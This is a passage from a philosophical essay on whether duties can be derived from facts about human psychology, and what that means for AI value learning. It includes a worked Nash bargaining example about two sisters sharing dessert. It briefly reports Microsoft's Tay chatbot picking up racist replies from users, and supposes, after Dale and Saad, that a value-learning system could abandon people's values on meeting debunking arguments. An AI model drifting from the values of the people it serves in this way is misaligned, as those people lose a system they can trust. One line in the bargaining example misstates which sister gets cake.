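The second premise isn't quite true as it stands. From "she eats cake on 73 evenings out of 100", it follows that either she eats cake on 73 evenings out of 100 or lying is wrong. But any other sentence could replace the part about lying, and the argument would still be valid. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a similar example and call the moral part of the conclusion groundless. They therefore adopt the philosopher Daniel Singer's more careful version, in which no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a "relevantly normative" conclusion.

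Hume's argument allows that there are duties and that facts are relevant to them. If we add the premise that people ought to keep their promises, the fact that the woman made one implies that she ought to keep it. Hume also connected morality to psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he traced moral distinctions to the approval and disapproval people feel when they contemplate a character or an action, although scholars disagree about exactly what he meant.

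G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, made a related argument about the word "good" in *Principia Ethica* (1903). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* applies it to the proposal that the good is what we desire to desire, which is close to Ashton and Franklin's idea of meta-preferences:

1. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", then nobody who understood the words could wonder whether what we desire to desire is good.
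2. People can wonder about this.
3. Therefore, "good" doesn't mean "what we desire to desire".

The woman wants to want less cake, but if that desire comes from her family's contempt, she can sensibly ask whether it is a good one. Moore thought that for any definition of "good" in natural or psychological terms, we can still sensibly ask whether something that fits the definition is good.

One objection to Moore's argument is that it would rule out every informative definition, since we can wonder whether a definition is true whenever it tells us something new. Another is that two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Water is H₂O, for example, though people once wondered whether it was. Moore's argument may therefore show that "good" isn't a synonym for any psychological term, but it leaves open whether goodness is a psychological property. Anyone who claims that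 it is has to give a reason.

### A promise

In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), John Searle tried to get from a plain fact to a duty. Applied to the last slice of cake, his argument runs:

1. The woman said to her sister, "I promise you the last slice."
2. So she promised her sister the last slice.
3. So she placed herself under an obligation to give her sister the slice.
4. So she is under an obligation to give her sister the slice.
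5. So, other things being equal, she ought to give her sister the slice.

Searle adds some factual conditions to the first step, for example that she wasn't acting in a play. He thinks the third line follows from what a promise is. The rule that promises create obligations makes promising possible, much as the rules of chess make checkmate possible.

R. M. Hare replied that this rule is itself a moral principle, which someone could reject. Similarly, under a duelling code, a man who is challenged has an obligation to fight, and a historian can report this without believing that the man ought to fight. If "obligation" in Searle's argument means only an obligation under the rules of promising, the last line doesn't follow. If it means more than that, Searle has already assumed in the third line what he wanted to prove.

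Searle's best answer is that, unlike a historian describing other people's customs, the woman used the practice of promising to make her sister leave the cake alone, so she can't reject its rules when they become inconvenient. This is persuasive, but mainly because exploiting her sister's trust would be unfair, which is a moral premise.

Even if the argument worked, it would derive little from psychology, because the woman would have the same obligation if she had secretly never meant to keep her word. A learner could identify that obligation from a record of her promises but not from a model of her desires alone.

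### Informed desires

Peter Railton relies on psychology more directly. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he says a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who craves milk but doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids instead.

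Railton proposes that what is good for someone is the same thing as what their informed self would want them to want, much as chemists identified water with H₂O. He defends the proposal by how much it explains. Moore's question can stay open without refuting him, because he isn't claiming that this is what "good" means in ordinary speech. The proposal shares the usual difficulty with idealised preferences, since the woman's informed self might, like SuperReasoner, have no settled view about cake. But it is a reasonable account of what is good for someone in cases like Lonnie's.

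Explaining why the woman shouldn't eat her sister's slice takes a theory of moral rightness as well as a theory of what is good for her. For moral rightness, Railton takes a social point of view and asks what people would approve of if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. Counting interests equally turns a theory of what is good for each person into a theory of what people ought to do. A psychologist couldn't derive this equal weighting from the woman's informed desires, because she might know everything about her sister's disappointment and still care more about her own dessert.

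Railton can reply that taking a moral point of view means counting everyone's interests, and that this idea helps explain social change, since norms that ignore a group's interests tend to cause discontent. This explains why people might come to accept impartial norms, but it doesn't give the woman a reason to follow them. Railton accepts that a rational person might have no reason to do what is morally right.

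### Natural goodness

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot judges living things by the way of life of their species. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats the kill without joining the hunt is defective, just as an oak with weak roots is. Human beings need to be able to rely on one another's word, so a person who breaks promises whenever it suits him has a defect too. Foot retells a story about the explorer Mikluho-Maklay, who had promised a man in his service never to photograph him. Maklay once found him asleep and could have taken a photograph without the man ever knowing, but he didn't.

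Foot's standard is how a species lives well, not how many descendants an individual leaves. She says a choice to remain childless need not be defective. Her theory therefore doesn't imply that the couple who use contraception are making a mistake, whereas a theory of error based on fitness would.

These facts about human life imply a duty only if people have reason to be good examples of their kind. John McDowell imagined a wolf that becomes able to reason and asks why it should join the hunt when it could doze and still take its share. The fact that wolves hunt in packs wouldn't answer its question. Foot replies that recognising and acting on reasons is part of being a good human being. In her view, someone who understands why promises matter but still demands a further reason to keep one is asking for something no theory could provide.

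This is a good reply to someone who already sees that promises give reasons, but biology alone doesn't establish that they do. Throughout recorded history, people have both kept promises to their friends and raided their neighbours. A naturalist who counts keeping promises as part of the human way of life and raiding as a defect has used a moral standard to tell them apart.

### Agency

Christine Korsgaard looks for obligation in what it takes to act at all. The argument of *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) is long, but its main steps are these:

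1. A person who can reflect on a desire can't act on it until she treats it as a reason.
2. Whether she treats it as a reason depends on how she understands herself, for example as a sister or a cook.
3. She needs some such identity because she is human, in the sense of being a creature that acts on reasons. If she values any of her identities, she must therefore value her own humanity.
4. Reasons are public, so if her humanity gives her reasons, other people's humanity does too.
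5. So she must value the humanity of others.

David Enoch objected to arguments of this type in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). If being an agent requires valuing humanity, the woman could ask why she should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who does everything an agent does except value humanity. Defenders of Korsgaard answer that only agents ask for reasons, so anyone who asks this question is already an agent. Enoch responds that even if people can't avoid being agents, that doesn't give them a reason to meet the standards of agency.

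The fourth step matters most for duties to others. Korsgaard supports it by pointing out that people hear one another's complaints as reasons and not as mere noise. If the woman's sister asks how she would like it if someone ate a slice she had been looking forward to, the woman can't easily treat the question as irrelevant. But she could understand her sister's reason without sharing it, just as a goalkeeper understands why the striker wants to score without wanting the same thing.

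G. A. Cohen raised the case of a mafioso who lives by a code of honour and would feel he had betrayed himself if he disobeyed an order to hurt someone. Korsgaard answered that the mafioso does have an obligation of a kind, but would give up his role if he reflected far enough. A psychologist could test whether reflection has this effect on real people. But if some of them reflected for years and kept the code, Korsgaard would say they had not followed the argument to its end, so her conclusion would rest on her argument and not on their psychology.

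### Is a reward function an "ought"?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of Hume's problem. In their version, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought", and a learner can't infer the second from the first without an assumption about the planner. In terms of probability, they say, the chance of a person's behaviour given a reward function is undefined until the learner decides how likely each planner is.

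As the comparison suggests, an extra premise is needed, but inferring someone's reward function is a different task from deriving a duty. A learner that solved the inference problem and established exactly how much a man wants his rival to fail painfully would still have no reason to help the man. A duty can also exist when nobody knows the reward function. For example, the woman's sister has a claim to the slice whether she loves cake or plans to feed it to the birds.

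Learning more about Alice could close only one of the two gaps. We could tell from the source code which of the two programs for Alice was trying to win money, at least if we trust the variable names. But no discovery about Alice would by itself imply that Bob ought to let her win.

Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison works better if a reward function represents what is good for a person and not just what motivates her. To say that the woman errs in the evening is to say that she ought to give tomorrow more weight, at least for her own sake. The theorem shows that her behaviour can't establish this normative claim, which is about prudence and doesn't cover what she owes her sister.

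Instead of trying to derive norms from data, a designer could assume a normative framework and use data only to estimate its parameters. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that this "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it", because assuming that human values form a utility function is already a normative commitment.

That is partly right. A utility function can be a harmless summary of someone's choices, and a designer makes the commitment when he builds a system to maximise it. Moving the gap can still be useful, because other people can dispute a premise once the designer writes it down. One such premise is that the system should serve what each user wants on reflection, unless this harms someone else. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that technical work often ignores the normative side of the subject.

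### Advice and its ends

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Roger Dearnaley tries to avoid Hume's problem. He normally uses "should" to mean that humans tend, for evolutionary reasons, to judge that someone should do something. Sometimes he means instead that a strategy tends to increase fitness, or that a design will make customers happier. He also urges people not to treat AI systems as having moral weight, which he calls practical advice from one human to another.

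Practical advice depends on a goal. "Don't build a system that might kill everyone" is good advice for anyone who wants people to survive. Almost everyone does, so Dearnaley can give this advice without a theory of duty. His advice about whose interests an AI system should serve is less secure.

Dearnaley observes that a beaver's dam serves the family that built it. Similarly, a developer might increase his evolutionary fitness by having a powerful system serve only his own relatives. Dearnaley answers that humans are social animals whose moral intuitions include fairness to every member of the group, and that a society punishes people who take more than their share. But a developer whose system was stronger than any government would have little punishment to fear, so an appeal to his fitness wouldn't give him a reason to share.

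The standard of happy customers would protect everyone, because Dearnaley counts all of humanity as customers. Neither biology nor engineering requires this. Engineers usually work for whoever pays them. By counting everyone as a customer, Dearnaley assumes that everyone's interests matter, which is a moral premise even if he describes it as a design decision.

A commenter objected that human values can't be equated with the good or the right. Dearnaley replied that he wanted to set those concepts aside, at least as moral realists understand them, because the people who use them have never agreed on what they are. This is a sensible reason for leaving them out of the definition of a research programme. Leaving them out also means that the research can't show that a developer who has no wish to serve humanity is obliged to do so.

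### Principles that data can't supply

A designer might add the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this would make the argument valid, but they reject the premise. Most people cheat a little, and nobody wants all the values they observe in others. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to talk from Twitter users, some of whom sent it racist and misogynistic messages. It began to reply in the same way, and Microsoft shut it down.

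Better data would help, but someone has to choose the data. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) describes a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded street in New York, it might have learned to jostle people instead. By choosing polite pedestrians, the developers had already applied a standard of good behaviour.

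Collecting opinions about right and wrong raises the same problem. The website Moral Machine has gathered over 30 million answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars, such as whether to save a younger person or an older one. Its designers left out race, which was probably wise, but they could not have derived that ethical decision from the answers. Majorities can also be badly wrong. Kim and colleagues give the example of Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1838, which voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the right to vote.

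These cases are strong evidence against copying people's behaviour or counting their votes, but weaker evidence against a more careful premise, such as that machines ought to have the values people would endorse after reflection. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) make an argument in *Taking Principles Seriously* that would apply to this premise too. Someone can always ask what justifies the premise, and a further fact about people won't be enough to justify it.

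Kim and colleagues would therefore start from independently justified ethical principles and use data only to apply them. They base their principles on the "universality of reason". A person who thinks that certain reasons justify her action must, to be consistent, accept that they justify the same action for anyone they apply to.

One result is a generalisation test. A plan passes if the person can rationally believe that she could still carry it out for the same reasons even if everyone with those reasons did the same. A shoplifter's plan to take a watch because he wants it and can get away with it fails, since shops would increase their security if everyone in his position stole. The woman's plan would also fail if she promised her sister the last slice only to stop her sister from eating it first. If everyone made such promises, nobody would leave a slice uneaten because of one.

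The principle determines what has to be true for a plan to be acceptable, and psychological observation shows whether it is true. In some places, drivers expect others to pull out into moving traffic, and make room for them. Elsewhere, drivers don't expect it and it causes accidents. Under Kim and colleagues' principle of maximising utility, a self-driving car should wait for a gap in the second kind of place, but perhaps not in the first. Drivers' opinions about the manoeuvre matter because they affect what drivers will do, not because they make the manoeuvre right.

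The principles themselves are open to challenge. Suppose someone eats dinner at five because she likes a quiet restaurant and the restaurant is quiet then. If everyone who liked quiet restaurants did the same, the restaurant would be full at five. Her plan therefore seems to fail the test for the same reason as the theft, even though she does nothing wrong.

The principle of respect for autonomy has a different problem. Kim and colleagues argue that anyone who interferes with another person's plans for certain reasons endorses interference with her own plans, and so contradicts herself. But she can accept that the other person has an equally good reason to interfere with her plans without wanting him to succeed, just as a goalkeeper can accept that a striker has good reason to try to score.

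Kim and colleagues also treat risk oddly. In one example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. They conclude that the driver must brake, because failing to brake would certainly kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, whereas braking might not cause a crash. But their formula requires only that it be possible for braking to harm nobody, "even if this improbable", so the driver would still have to brake if doing so had a 99% chance of killing a family in the car behind.

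Kim and colleagues say they don't try to defend their principles in detail. They are right that someone has to supply a moral premise. But people disagree about moral principles as well as preferences, so a designer who adopts these principles still has to explain to everyone else why a machine should follow them.

### Debunking by evolution

Facts about psychology can also seem to count against a moral belief. Dale and Saad illustrate this with a thought experiment, following the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your justification for holding it.

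In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. Their premises are that selection shaped our values and that it doesn't track moral truth. Some of these arguments are directed only at particular beliefs, such as the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or that animals matter less than people, while others are directed at morality as a whole.

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) is the best-known general argument against moral realism, the view that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If evolution had no connection with those truths, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched them. Realists could instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who detected the truths, but we can explain why people care for their children without that assumption, because parents who did so left more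 descendants.

Street concludes that moral truths depend on our attitudes. If so, the evolutionary origin of our moral beliefs gives us less reason to doubt them. Dale and Saad compare morality to etiquette. Different customs would have produced different rules about forks, but this gives us no reason to doubt the rules we have. They add that the view doesn't fully protect moral beliefs, since someone might give one up after reflecting on where it came from, and the view itself could be a target for debunking.

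In one realist reply, Enoch suggests that survival is usually good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards moral beliefs that helped them survive, so if he is right, many of these beliefs would also be true. Street objects that he relies on a moral belief, that survival is good, when the reliability of moral beliefs is in doubt. Enoch can answer that nobody could defend the reliability of eyesight without relying on some observations either. The comparison helps him, but we can check eyesight against touch and measurement, and it is less clear what we could check moral beliefs against.

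Other critics say that debunking arguments would also undermine our beliefs about numbers and physical objects, because evolution shaped how we reason about those too. Debunkers can reply that an ancestor who miscounted lions was in danger, whereas nobody has identified a similar danger in being wrong about an independent moral fact. Another objection is that people can correct their values by reasoning, as many did when they rejected slavery. Street answers that they reason from other values, which evolution also influenced.

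Whether debunking arguments work in general is therefore unresolved, and even a successful one would only remove support from beliefs about duties, not create a duty. Debunking also has little bearing on what a person values. Evolution may explain why the woman loves sugar, but her love of sugar isn't a belief that could turn out to be false, so a kitchen assistant doesn't have to correct it. Her belief that she owes more to her sister than to a stranger is more open to debunking, because evolution favours helping relatives whether or not anyone owes them more.

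Dale and Saad show that debunking arguments could cause trouble for value learning even if they are unsound. People may want their values to take account of the best evidence, including evidence about where those values came from. A system that learned their preferences would then have to assess debunking arguments on their behalf. If it never encountered such arguments in training, it might change its values when it encountered them later. If it learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice has tribal origins, it might go on to reject people's special concern for their friends and family, which may have similar origins.

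Hiding the arguments from a capable system probably wouldn't work, because it could find them online or derive them itself. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach, in which several moral views share influence over what a system does. This would limit the damage from any single argument. But someone has to decide which views to include, and a debunking argument could target that decision too.

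### What psychology can add

Psychology can still change what a reasonable person believes about her duties, if she already accepts some moral premises.

One contribution is evidence about what people are able to do. Many philosophers hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what she can't do. This principle allows a fact to cancel a duty, but it isn't a counterexample to Hume, because the principle is itself a premise that connects facts with duties. It also works in only one direction, since the woman's ability to give away her dessert every evening doesn't imply that she ought to.

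Banerjee and colleagues modelled drivers whose attention is too limited to keep every object on the road in mind. If real drivers are like this, a duty to notice every parked car would be too demanding, but a duty to slow down on a street full of parked cars would not. It is harder to decide whether temptation makes something impossible. The woman eats fruit on 27 evenings out of 100, so she is capable of turning cake down, but this doesn't prove that she could have done so on each of the other 73. If someone gets drunk and can't drive his injured friend to hospital, his inability may not excuse him, because he could have stayed sober.

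Psychologists can also find evidence that a moral intuition is unreliable. If people judge a treatment differently when the same results are described as deaths instead of survivors, at least one of their judgments is unreliable. Kim and colleagues cite research in which professional ethicists were as vulnerable to irrelevant influences as other people.

To call an influence irrelevant, though, we need a view about what is relevant. Everyone agrees that the wording of a question doesn't affect which treatment is right, but people agree less about whether distance affects what we owe others. An experiment could show that people feel more obliged to rescue a child in front of them than one in another country, but it couldn't show that they are wrong to. Selim Berker made this point in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) against arguments that use brain scans to discredit some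 moral intuitions. He argued that their moral conclusions rest entirely on a judgement about which factors matter, not on the scans.

The most developed proposal uses psychology to work out what people could agree to. Contractualism holds that people should follow the principles or arrangements they would agree to under fair conditions. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take such agreement as their moral ideal and ask how an AI system could approximate it, since the system can't gather everyone to negotiate before each decision.

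Levine and colleagues describe several methods, of which negotiation between the people affected comes closest to the ideal but takes the most time. A system could instead simulate the negotiation using models of each person, or ask what would happen if everyone followed a given rule. Applying a rule that people have already agreed on takes the least effort. Research in cognitive science suggests that people use several such shortcuts themselves, and Levine and colleagues want AI systems to choose between the methods according to the stakes and the effort each one takes.

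They use the Nash bargaining solution as one possible measure of an ideal agreement. For each arrangement, we work out how much each person gains compared with having no agreement, and multiply the gains. The best arrangement has the highest product. Suppose that the woman and her sister share a kitchen, and that the assistant makes one dessert for both of them each evening.

| Arrangement | Woman's gain | Sister's gain | Sum | Product |
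|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake every evening | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Fruit every evening | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cake and fruit on alternate evenings | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 5 |

An assistant that maximised the sum of each person's gains would serve cake every evening. Maximising the product would instead lead to taking turns, because the product falls sharply when one person gains very little.

The assistant also has to decide how much effort to put into finding an agreement. Levine and colleagues would have it choose the method with the highest net benefit:

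net benefit = expected product of gains − cost of the method

Suppose that following the rule of taking turns costs 0.1, for a net benefit of 4.9. Interviewing both sisters might reveal a better arrangement, with a product of 6, but cost 2. The net benefit would then be 4, so the assistant should follow the rule.

Subtracting the cost creates a problem that the Nash solution was meant to avoid. If we measure the sister's gains in units half as large, her numbers double and so do all the products, so the ranking of arrangements stays the same. But the rule now has a net benefit of 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, and the interviews have 12 − 2 = 10, so the assistant should now interview them, although only the units have changed. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to formalise their approach. A designer could reduce the problem by fixing a common scale, but that would require comparing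 gains between people, which the Nash solution doesn't need.

The agreement also depends on what happens if they don't agree. Suppose the woman can buy cake at work, so having no agreement is worth 2 to her. Her gain from cake every evening falls from 4 to 2, and her gain from taking turns falls from 2.5 to 0.5. The products are now 2 for cake every evening and 1 for taking turns, while fruit every evening would leave her worse off than having no agreement. The sister therefore gets cake every evening because the woman can buy cake at work.

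Psychologists could measure all these gains accurately and predict that both sisters would accept the deal, but whether it is fair depends on whether the woman's bakery should count in her favour. Levine and colleagues mention a different standard, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that principles should be ones nobody could reasonably reject. The sister might well reject an arrangement that gives her less because she has fewer alternatives. Asking people what they would accept can't settle whether her objection is reasonable, since people with few alternatives often accept bad terms.
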